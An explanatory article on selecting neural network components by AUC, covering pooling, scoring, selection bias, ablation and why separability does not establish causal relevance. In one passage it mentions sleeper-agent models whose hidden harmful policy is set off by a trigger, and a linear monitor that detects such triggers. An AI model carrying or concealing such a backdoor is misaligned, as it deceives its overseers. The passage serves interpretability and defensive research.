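# Selecting neural network components by AUC, and whether separability shows causal relevance

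## What does it mean to rank a network's components by AUC?

A neural network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Researchers who want to know how a network produces some behaviour, such as toxic text, have to decide which of those numbers to look at. One common method is to collect examples with and without the behaviour, run the network on both groups, score each component by how well its activity tells the groups apart, and rank the components by score. A common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). The highest-scoring components become candidates for explaining the behaviour or for an edit meant to change it.

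Researchers use this method in different fields. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies it to a protein language model, a network trained on amino-acid sequences, and matches each neuron with the biological concept on which it has the highest AUC. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses AUC as one way to rank a language model's learned features by how well they distinguish reasoning text from other text. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) ranked neurons by how well they detected toxic sentences, then reduced the activity of the best detectors to make language models less toxic.

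### The parts that get a score

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called its activations, while its weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

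Each layer of the network adds something to the vector at each token, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any layer as the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can subtract one and let the rest of the computation continue.

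Each layer adds to a token's vector through its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give the other positions in the text, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

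Neurons are easy to score, since each has one activation per token, but they are often hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find units that are easier to interpret. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry has its own activation and is called an SAE latent, or a "feature" in many papers. For example, in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) rewrote vectors of 256 numbers with a dictionary of 1,024 latents, of which about 16 are active at a time.

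Researchers can instead start from a label and train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. Its weights define a direction in activation space, and an activation's position along that direction is again a single number. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable from the activations. Here, "component" means a neuron, an attention head, an SAE latent or a direction in activation space.

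### From activations to an AUC

Scoring a component by AUC requires one number per example, but a neuron has a different activation at every token. Suau and colleagues therefore took each neuron's largest activation over the tokens of each sentence, for 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences. They then treated each neuron as a toxicity detector.

A detector flags every example whose activation is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lets in fewer non-target examples but misses more targets. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of target examples above it (the true positive rate) against the share of non-target examples above it (the false positive rate). The AUC is the area under that curve.

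There is a second definition, which gives the same number and is easier to think with. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen target example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target example. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists. Their procedure compares every target example with every non-target example, gives each pair 1 if the target scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the target scores lower, and takes the average:

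AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of pairs)

In one example, a reader rated 109 CT images for abnormality on a five-point scale. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images form 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. The abnormal image received the higher rating in 2,642 of these pairs, counting each tie as half, which gives an AUC of 0.893.

A component might have activations of 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.8 on four target examples, and 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 on five non-target examples.

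| Target activation | Non-target activations below it | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 5 |
| 2.4 | 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 3 |

There are no ties, and the target has the higher value in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85. The area under the curve gives the same answer. As the threshold falls, it passes two targets before it reaches the first non-target, at 2.0. The curve therefore has a height of 0.5 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, 0.75 over the next fifth, and 1 over the remaining three fifths. The area is 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.85.

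An AUC of 1.0 means that every target example scores above every non-target example, so some threshold separates them perfectly. An AUC of 0.5 means that the component does no better than chance at ranking a random pair. Reversing the sign of every activation of the component in the table lowers its AUC from 0.85 to 0.15, because the target example now scores higher in only 3 of the 20 pairs. A component that is reliably low on target examples separates them just as well as one that is reliably high. For this reason, *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a paper on gene expression, measures performance by the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC.

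Not everyone who ranks components does this. *Induction Meets Biology* reverses the score only for neurons whose activations are mostly negative. In *PEAK*, a method for removing concepts from image generators, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the direction because they want SAE latents that are more active when the prompt asks for nudity. For them, a value below 0.5 counts against a latent. The editing method of Suau and colleagues leaves every neuron at or below 0.5 unchanged, even one at 0.15, which discriminates as well as one at 0.85.

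AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If every activation in the table were a thousand times smaller, the AUC would still be 0.85, but the component would add far less to the residual stream (unless the weights that follow made up for it). AUC is also subject to sampling error. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.13 for the nine examples in the table, which is large when chance and perfect separation are only 0.5 apart. A researcher who ranks thousands of components on few examples should expect some of them to reach the top by luck. *Induction Meets Biology* checks for this by repeating the scoring with randomly sampled tokens in place of each concept and recording the best AUC that each neuron reaches by chance.

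AUC is one of several separability scores, and papers often combine it with others. None of these scores requires changing anything inside the network. Choosing components by such a score is discriminative selection.

### Editing a component

To find out what a component does, a researcher has to intervene on it while the network runs. Ablation removes its contribution, by setting the activation to zero or to a reference value such as its average. For a direction w in activation space, ablation means subtracting from the activation vector h the part that lies along w:

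h′ = h − (h·w ÷ ‖w‖²) w

Damping is milder and multiplies the activation by a factor between 0 and 1. In the version that Suau and colleagues propose, the factor for any neuron with an AUC above 0.5 is 2 × (1 − AUC), so a neuron with an AUC of 0.85 keeps 30 per cent of its activation, and a perfect detector keeps none. To steer the network, the researcher picks a direction v and a strength α, and adds αv to h as the network computes its output.

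A component has causal relevance when a specified intervention on it changes a specified output. Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as the difference in some measure of the output between the ordinary run and the edited run. The effect may therefore depend on the choice of measure and edit. In one language model, Suau and colleagues found that toxicity began to rise again when they zeroed more than about 2,000 of the top-ranked neurons, while halving the activations still worked well with up to about 4,000.

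Whether a latent is causally relevant can depend on which output is measured. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied a network that estimates the direction a particle came from, using light signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They identified SAE latents that track physical properties of an event, such as its brightness and signal quality, and checked them on held-out data and across separately trained dictionaries. Removing or overwriting these latents, individually or in groups, barely changed the predicted direction, whereas replacing the whole vector with its mean turned the prediction by an average of 56°. They then trained a second output module to predict the size of the directional error from the same vector. That module did depend on several of the brightness and quality latents.

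Causal relevance also varies in strength. A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the component degrades the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that component keeps its normal activations and everything else gets reference values. Barez and colleagues express both as fractions. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a task, 0.20 after the ablation of a component, and 0.16 when only that component works normally. The component's necessity is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, and its sufficiency is 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.20.

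As this example suggests, a component can be necessary but far from sufficient. Barez and colleagues describe a real case, the induction head, which is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it finds the earlier B and promotes C, the token that followed it. In small attention-only transformers, ablating induction heads damages the ability to learn from context. But an induction head is not sufficient by itself, because it relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it. A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a network carries the same information along two routes, either may be enough for the behaviour, and ablating one will change little, so an ablation without effect is weaker evidence that a component is irrelevant than it may seem.

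An ablation that has an effect still needs a comparison, since damage to almost any part of a network may have some effect. The usual comparison is a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to random components that resemble the selected ones in number, layer, activity or size of edit. In a simple version, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator to suppress seven SAE latents that responded to nudity prompts. The number of exposed body parts an automatic detector found in a set of test images fell from 582 to 6. When they applied the same procedure to seven random latents, the detector found 619.

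### The inference in dispute

People who select components by AUC and then edit them, or hold them responsible for the behaviour, rely on an argument that has roughly this form:

1. The component's activation separates examples of the behaviour from other examples.
2. So the component represents the behaviour.
3. So editing the component will change the behaviour.

Suau and colleagues write that a neuron's "power to discriminate toxic sentences" reveals whether it is responsible for toxicity. They tested this claim by intervening on the selected neurons and on random ones, while other papers stop at the ranking.

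The first line is a measurement, and with enough examples there is little to dispute. For some purposes, that measurement is enough. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off a hidden, harmful policy. A single direction in the activations identified the triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. A monitor built on that direction works whether or not the model uses the direction.

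Much of the trouble comes from the word "represents". It can mean only that the behaviour is decodable from the component, in which case the second line repeats the first and nothing follows about edits. A stronger meaning would match how Barez and colleagues define a feature, as a structure in activation space that is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. On that definition, the move from representation to editing is reasonable, at least for some edits, but an AUC establishes only that the component is predictive. The argument seems valid because the reader can take "represents" in the weak sense when moving from the AUC to representation, and in the strong sense when moving from representation to editing.

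The argument is therefore logically invalid, but ranking by AUC might still work in practice. If components with a high AUC usually had large effects, the ranking would be a quick and sensible way to choose what to edit, and the occasional exception would do little harm. The question from here on is the empirical one of whether editing the components that best separate the cases changes the behaviour, and whether it does so more than the same edit to other components.

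## How are components scored and selected in practice?

The ranking procedure leaves the researcher to choose which examples to compare, how to reduce a component's activations to one number per example, which score to use, how many components to keep and how to check them. Each choice affects which components rank highest.

### Choosing the examples

A high score means that a component separates the chosen targets from the chosen non-targets, so the choice of non-targets matters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the non-targets are the names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well. If they are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person will score well.

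One remedy is to match the two sets closely. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write 100 pairs of image prompts, such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". Some pairs still differ in other ways, because the non-target prompt adds a white suit or a silk gown. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens. Without this grouping, its probes would mostly reflect differences between answers and lengths.

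### Reducing many tokens to one number

Suau and colleagues pooled each sentence's activations by taking the maximum. The other common pooling rules are the mean over all tokens and the activation at the last token.

The rule can change which of two sentences scores higher. Suppose a latent reaches 8 on one insult in the middle of a 20-token target sentence and is 0 elsewhere in it, while it stays at 0.5 throughout a non-target sentence.

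| Pooling rule | Target sentence | Non-target sentence | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 0.5 | target |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.5 | non-target |
| Last token | 0 | 0.5 | non-target |

If every pair of sentences looked like this, the latent would have an AUC of 1 under maximum pooling and 0 under the other two rules.

Maximum pooling works well for brief cues. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares classifiers that detect hallucinations (made-up claims) in language models' answers. Maximum pooling beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 2.1 AUC points on average. But it also favours components tied to particular words. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), a language model judge picked the right text out of ten in 95.0 per cent of cases from descriptions of the text's max-pooled latents. When asked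 which list of latents described a text's characteristics more completely, the judge chose latents from an SAE trained on averaged activations 79.7 per cent of the time.

The maximum also depends on text length. If a component's activations are random noise and the target texts are twice as long as the others, the highest activation in a pair of one target and one other text falls in the target text two times out of three. The component therefore gets an AUC of 0.67 without responding to anything in the text.

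Mean pooling largely avoids this problem but loses detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging over a French text makes it impossible to tell a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole text. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE latents to choose training data, uses the last token for this reason and reports a small advantage over the mean. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also uses the last token, following most earlier probing studies. No rule is best for every purpose, and components may rank differently under different rules.

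### Comparing the scores

The table gives several common scores for the component from the earlier worked example, which had activations of 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.8 on targets, and 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 on non-targets. In the table, m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations on targets and non-targets, s₁ and s₀ are the corresponding standard deviations, s is the standard deviation of all the activations, π is the share of examples that are targets, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of targets and non-targets.

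| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | share of target–non-target pairs in which the target is higher, with ties as half | 0.85 |
| Average precision | for each target, the share of targets among examples scoring at least as high, averaged over all targets | 0.85 |
| Difference of class means | m₁ − m₀ | 1.19 |
| d′ (d-prime) | (m₁ − m₀) ÷ √((s₁² + s₀²) ÷ 2) | 1.39 |
| Correlation with the label | (m₁ − m₀) × √(π(1 − π)) ÷ s | 0.62 |
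| Mann–Whitney U (a rank test) | sum of the targets' ranks − n₁(n₁ + 1) ÷ 2 | 17 |

The Mann–Whitney test is a standard test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another. To compute U, rank all nine activations from lowest to highest. The targets have ranks 9, 8, 6 and 4, which add up to 27. The lowest total that four examples could have is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and 27 − 10 = 17 is the number of pairs that the targets win. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the AUC:

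AUC = U ÷ (n₁ × n₀) = 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85

AUC is the Mann–Whitney statistic rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If all components are scored on the same examples and there are no ties, ranking them by the test's two-sided p-value gives the same order as ranking them by how far their AUC is from 0.5.

Unlike AUC, the difference of class means depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing it by the spread removes this dependence and gives d′. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses d′ to measure separation along a steering direction. Correlation with the label also divides by a spread, but it varies with the share of examples that are targets.

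There is an exact link between d′ and AUC when the activations in each class follow a normal distribution. The difference between a random target and a random non-target is then also normal, with mean m₁ − m₀ and variance s₁² + s₀². The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of about 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives about 0.92. For the component in the table, the formula gives an AUC of 0.84, close to the true 0.85. The formula can be far off for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs.

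Other scores come from probes. An attention head outputs a vector, so a researcher can train one probe on each head and rank the heads by the probes' accuracy on held-out examples, as inference-time intervention does to choose which heads to edit. A researcher can also train a single probe on many components and rank them by the size of their coefficients. Each coefficient depends partly on the other components in the probe. If two neurons carry the same signal, the probe may split the weight between them or give it all to one. Coefficients also depend on scale, because a neuron with small activations needs a larger coefficient to have the same influence.

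Unlike AUC, average precision depends on class balance. AUC compares pairs of one target and one non-target, so the proportions in the dataset do not affect it. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are targets, and it falls as non-targets become more common. A detector that performs at chance has an average precision roughly equal to the share of targets, which is 0.5 in a balanced set but 0.2 for the 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences that Suau and colleagues used. If each non-target in the example appeared four times, the AUC would still be 0.85, but the average precision would drop to 0.69. Suau and colleagues switched from average precision to AUC partly because the chance level of AUC is always 0.5.

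Because AUC ignores class balance, it can hide a high share of false positives when the target is rare. A detector that catches 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other texts looks good on an ROC curve, but if one text in a hundred is a target, only about 8 per cent of the flagged texts are targets. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, therefore also reports F1 on unbalanced data. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are targets) with recall (the share of targets found).

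The choice of score may matter less than the choice of examples. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of picking the single best neuron for each of over 100 properties of text. They tested the difference of means, the F-statistic (which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them), mutual information, probe coefficients and an exact search. Average F1 was between 0.818 and 0.832 for these methods, compared with 0.573 for random neurons. The difference of means took 0.3 seconds and the exact search took 53 seconds. However, the comparison covered only neurons that had already passed a filter based on the difference of means, which probably made the methods agree more.

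### How AUC treats latents that rarely fire

When a component is usually zero, many pairs tie. Suppose a latent fires on 30 per cent of targets and never on a non-target. The target has the higher activation in 30 per cent of pairs and the other 70 per cent tie at zero, so the AUC is 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65. That score looks mediocre even though every example on which the latent fires is a target.

For a latent that is simply on or off, the general formula is

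AUC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀) ÷ 2

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of targets and non-targets on which it fires. A latent that fires on 80 per cent of targets and 40 per cent of non-targets has an AUC of 0.70 and so ranks above the perfectly precise one. With 500 targets and 2,000 non-targets, two-thirds of its activations would be false alarms. Average precision puts the two latents in the opposite order, at 0.31 for the noisy latent and 0.44 for the precise one.

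The precise latent is attractive for editing because zeroing it leaves every non-target text in the sample untouched. But it can affect at most 30 per cent of the targets, so a researcher would need several such latents to cover the behaviour. Ranking by AUC tends to favour broad latents over narrow ones like these. For example, the SAE-A baseline in *AxBench* computes every latent's AUC on 144 training texts and keeps only the best one for each concept, according to *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at precision and recall separately. High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text. Low precision with high recall suggests a broader concept or a neuron with several unrelated meanings.

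### Why the best of many scores is too high

After scoring, the researcher decides how many components to keep. *MAxBench* (2026) scores every SAE latent by how well it separates two classes and takes the top k, while Suau and colleagues intervene on every neuron that scores above 0.5.

How far luck alone can raise the top score is easy to estimate. For a component that carries no information and has no ties, the standard deviation of the AUC is

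√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) ÷ (12 × n₁ × n₀))

With 50 examples per class, the AUC of an uninformative component has a standard deviation of about 0.058, so a single such component will rarely score above 0.62. But an SAE may have 16,384 latents, and the highest of that many independent draws from a normal distribution is on average almost four standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring uninformative latent should therefore have an AUC of about 0.73, or about 0.56 with 500 targets and 2,000 non-targets.

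Chance produces less extreme scores among real latents. Many are correlated, so there are fewer independent chances of a high score. Ties also limit the scores of rare latents. A latent that fires on only five of the 100 texts cannot score above 0.55. Selection inflates the scores of informative components too, because the top-ranked ones are disproportionately those whose scores were high by chance.

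The simplest way to avoid inflated scores is to choose components on one set of examples and report their scores on another. Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts and used a separate 1,755 for all their estimates and interventions. The two sets also need to be free of examples closely related to each other. *VFUSE* (2026) looks for signs of virulence inside protein models, and its best probe had an AUC of 0.877 on randomly held-out proteins. When each cluster of related proteins was kept within a single set, the AUC fell to 0.817, which suggests that the probe scored higher on the random split partly by recognising protein families.

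A permutation test is useful when examples are scarce. The researcher shuffles the labels, rescores every component, records the highest score, and repeats this many times. The highest score on the real labels has to be high relative to those from the shuffled labels. Shuffling leaves the activations unchanged, so the test accounts for their correlations and ties. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses a null distribution for the highest score and resamples the data to check how stable the top ranks are.

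Researchers who want a list of components can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is there by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m components from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times q ÷ m, where q is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate, and keeps every component up to that point. With q = 0.05, a list of 200 components should contain at most about ten false discoveries. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or dependent only in certain ways. *VFUSE* applies it to Mann–Whitney tests on 12,288 latents.

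*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes an alternative for correlated latents, based on a method from *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). The researcher builds a "knockoff" of each latent, a copy that keeps the correlations among latents but has no link of its own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than its knockoff by a large enough margin. The number of knockoffs that score higher than their latents by the same margin is an estimate of the number of false discoveries.

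All these methods test whether the separation is real, but even an untrained network can produce real separation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes and SAEs can produce plausible findings even on networks with random weights. These networks still transform their input, so their activations carry information about the words, and the separation can pass a test on held-out data. Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the separation depends on training.

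### Scoring components together

Scoring components one at a time does not measure how well they work together. SAEs, for example, are prone to feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because more specific latents fire instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95 per cent of such words. If it never fires on other words, its AUC is 0.975. A second latent that fires only on the missing 5 per cent has an AUC of 0.525 and would rank low, but the two together separate the classes perfectly. Conversely, two latents that fire on the same examples can both rank high, although the second adds nothing.

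Sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to language models, trains a linear classifier that can use at most k components. Finding the best set of k is computationally hard, so researchers use shortcuts. Some rank components individually and fit a classifier to the top k. Others choose components jointly, for example by training a probe on all of them with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Joint selection is not always better. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, it was slightly worse than ranking by difference of means for one neuron (0.818 against 0.832) and slightly better for eight (0.906 against 0.890). *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found the opposite pattern with correlated concepts. Joint selection was better for small sets, and difference of means generally overtook it between five and ten neurons.

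*SAEBench* combines the two approaches by ranking latents individually and then using the top-ranked ones together in a classifier. Its sparse-probing test covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues take 4,000 training texts of up to 128 tokens, average each latent over the tokens, and pick the one, two or five latents with the largest difference between class means. They then train a classifier on those latents and measure its accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

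Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test on the same SAE with five random seeds. Accuracy with a single latent averaged 0.722, and Chanin estimates that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable from one run each. The threshold was only 0.004 for a variant of the test with 113 datasets. Chanin also trained four similar types of SAE three times each, and a different type scored highest each time on the original test with one latent. The test did better on artificial data with known features, where SAEs that had recovered the features more accurately tended to score higher.

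Another of Chanin's checks bears on whether separability shows causal relevance. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder determines the direction each latent adds to the network's activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder, so each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. Sparse-probing accuracy with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, but the score on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The shuffle would not have changed AUC either, because AUC depends only on the activations. An SAE with random weights and a similar number of active latents still reached 0.744 on sparse probing, so a fairly high accuracy does not show that the SAE has learned anything.

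Gurnee and colleagues ablated individual neurons that separated people by gender, occupation or whether they were still alive, and found little effect on the model's ability to classify people in those ways. They suggest that the neurons may respond to a fact computed earlier, or that other neurons can serve the same function.

### AUC as a check in an image generator

In their image-generator study, Jiang and colleagues used AUC differently, to check latents chosen by another score. Their generator makes an image by removing random noise over many steps. At each step, they averaged the activation of each of 1,280 SAE latents over all positions in the image. They then scored each latent by multiplying its average activation by the share of steps in which it was among the most active. They kept the latents that scored high on nudity prompts and low on the matched prompts.

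Jiang and colleagues then computed a separate AUC for each selected latent at every step, and the average stayed above 0.8 throughout. They don't mention using new prompts for this check, so selection may have raised the average somewhat. Chance cannot account for most of it, though, because with 100 prompts per class, the best of 1,280 uninformative latents should reach an AUC of only about 0.64.

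They also zeroed groups of latents to see what each group controlled. Zeroing the latent that responded to bellies cut an automatic detector's count of exposed bellies from 132 to 37, with much smaller effects on other body parts. The three latents for breasts were less specific. Zeroing them cut detections of breasts from 283 to 7, but also cut detections of armpits from 115 to 38 and of bellies from 132 to 52.

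These latents separate the prompts and affect the images, but the result does not show that AUC is a good way to find them. Jiang and colleagues selected for strong activation, which AUC ignores, and an edit removes more when the latent is strongly active. They compared their score with activation strength alone, frequency alone and a random choice, but did not test latents selected by AUC.

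## Why can a component separate the cases without affecting the output?

AUC depends only on a component's activations and the labels of the cases. Editing the component changes the output only through later parts of the network, which the AUC calculation doesn't include. A component with an AUC of 1 can therefore have no effect on the output, and one with an AUC of 0.5 can have a large effect.

The causal conclusions that an AUC can support depend partly on what the labels describe. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) explains this for brain recordings. If the labels describe a stimulus that the experimenter assigned at random, activity that differs between the labels must be an effect of the stimulus. If the labels describe the subject's response, the activity may cause the response, or something earlier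 may cause both.

When the labels describe the input, such as whether a prompt asks for nudity, separating the cases can show that the input affects the network component. When the labels describe the output, such as whether a model refuses a request, a component that separates the cases may contribute to the refusal or only share a cause with it.

### Separation without an effect

The simplest case is a component whose signal the rest of the network doesn't use. For example, a network that answers yes or no might have a neuron that outputs 1 whenever the answer will be yes and 0 otherwise. This neuron has an AUC of 1, but if all its outgoing weights are zero, changing its value doesn't affect the answer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information forward whether or not later layers use it, so unused signals can easily arise.

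The component may also detect something that only correlates with the true cause. Suppose a network classifies a customer's message as a complaint if it contains the word "refund". A different neuron detects exclamation marks, which appear in 90 per cent of the messages with "refund" and 10 per cent of the others. The neuron has an AUC of 0.9, but ablating it leaves the classification unchanged. It may still affect something else, such as the tone of a reply, which the ablation would then damage. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this structure for refusals. An activation may accurately predict that a model will refuse because an earlier layer encodes a different concept, which affects both the activation and the refusal.

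Better examples can reveal that a neuron only tracks something correlated with the class. If a neuron responds to exclamation marks, for example, its AUC falls to 0.5 when they are equally common in both classes. But if two neurons always have the same activation and the output depends only on the second, they have the same AUC on every dataset. Only editing one of them or examining the weights that follow can show which one affects the output. If the output instead depends on the larger of the two activations, ablating either neuron alone leaves it unchanged, but ablating both changes it.

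A signal can also occur at a token position that does not affect the output. A language model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. Suppose an MLP neuron in the final layer fires on the word "refund" in the middle of every complaint and never fires on other messages. Under maximum pooling, its AUC is 1. No attention head comes after that MLP, so nothing can carry the neuron's activation to the last position, where the model begins its reply. Ablating the neuron can change only the prediction of the word after "refund", and the prompt already contains that word.

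Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case like this in a vision transformer they had trained to count between one and ten objects in simple images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a class token, which it uses to produce the answer. To test whether a token mattered at a given layer, Huang and Chang replaced its vector with the vector from a run on a different image, a method called activation patching. In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the total count from a single object token with an accuracy above 90 per cent, but replacing the object tokens' vectors no longer changed the answer.

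The architecture partly explains this, because an object patch cannot affect the class token after the last attention step. But the class token showed a similar gap. Probes could predict the count from it with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, yet patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing to the class token in the middle layers, which would reduce the effect of patching it there.

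### Effects without separation

A component can also affect the output without separating the cases. Suppose a and b are independent fair bits and the output is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The bit a is 1 in half of the cases with an output of 1 and in half of the cases with an output of 0, so its AUC is 0.5. The same is true of b. Yet flipping either bit always flips the output. A linear probe on both bits doesn't separate the cases either, because every weighted sum of a and b also has an AUC of 0.5.

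The example works even if only one of the bits is fair. If a is fair but b is 1 in only 10 per cent of cases, a's AUC rises to 0.9 and b's stays at 0.5, although flipping either bit still has exactly the same effect. The choice of examples matters here too, since a has an AUC of 1 if b is 0 in every example.

Weichwald and colleagues do treat a feature that is unrelated to the response as a non-cause, but only by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal structure requires it. XOR violates this assumption because a affects the output yet is independent of it. Exact duplicates also violate it. Under another of Weichwald and colleagues' rules, a feature that varies with the response is not a direct cause if it adds no information once all the other features are known. If two neurons always have identical activations, neither adds information once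 the other is known, so the rule would exclude a neuron even if it alone produced the output. Networks often carry redundant information, so faithfulness is a risky assumption for them.

A component that never varies is a simpler case. Let s be 1 for targets and 0 for non-targets, and let c be 1 for every input. The network answers yes when s + c is above 1.5. Every pair of examples ties on c, so its AUC is 0.5. If c is set to zero, the sum never exceeds 1, so the network never answers yes.

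Language models contain something close to this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and nearly constant across inputs. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Setting four of these numbers to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 per cent and left it unable to predict text, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the vectors containing these activations also keep nearly the same direction across inputs and tasks.

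Sun and colleagues also zeroed the same number of median-sized activations with no loss of performance, but that edit was far smaller. Comparing the effects of setting the large activations to zero and to their average is more informative. It shows that the network depends on the large values but not on their variation. Because AUC ignores scale, this small variation could in principle separate some pair of classes, and a researcher who relied on that separation would be selecting activations for variation that doesn't affect performance.

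Huang and Chang's counting network gives a less extreme example. In its middle layers, probes recovered the total count from object patches only weakly. But when Huang and Chang patched an object's token from an image with two objects into an image with one, the answer changed from one to two. They saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. Patching replaces the whole vector, so it may transfer information that a linear probe for the count cannot recover.

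### When a classifier weight only cancels noise

A high AUC at least shows that a component varies with the label. A large weight in a probe does not show even that. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem with two recording channels. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a distractor, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the distractor:

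x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best linear classifier uses the difference x₁ − x₂, which equals s. It therefore gives both channels weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the signal's strength in each channel a pattern. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

A channel that does not separate the classes on its own can even have the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ by 3 in x₁ and are equal in x₂, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. By the formula that links d′ and AUC, x₁ alone has an AUC of about 0.98, x₂ alone has 0.5, and the weighted sum has more than 0.999.

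To turn a filter w into a pattern, multiply it by the covariance matrix of the channels:

pattern ∝ Σw

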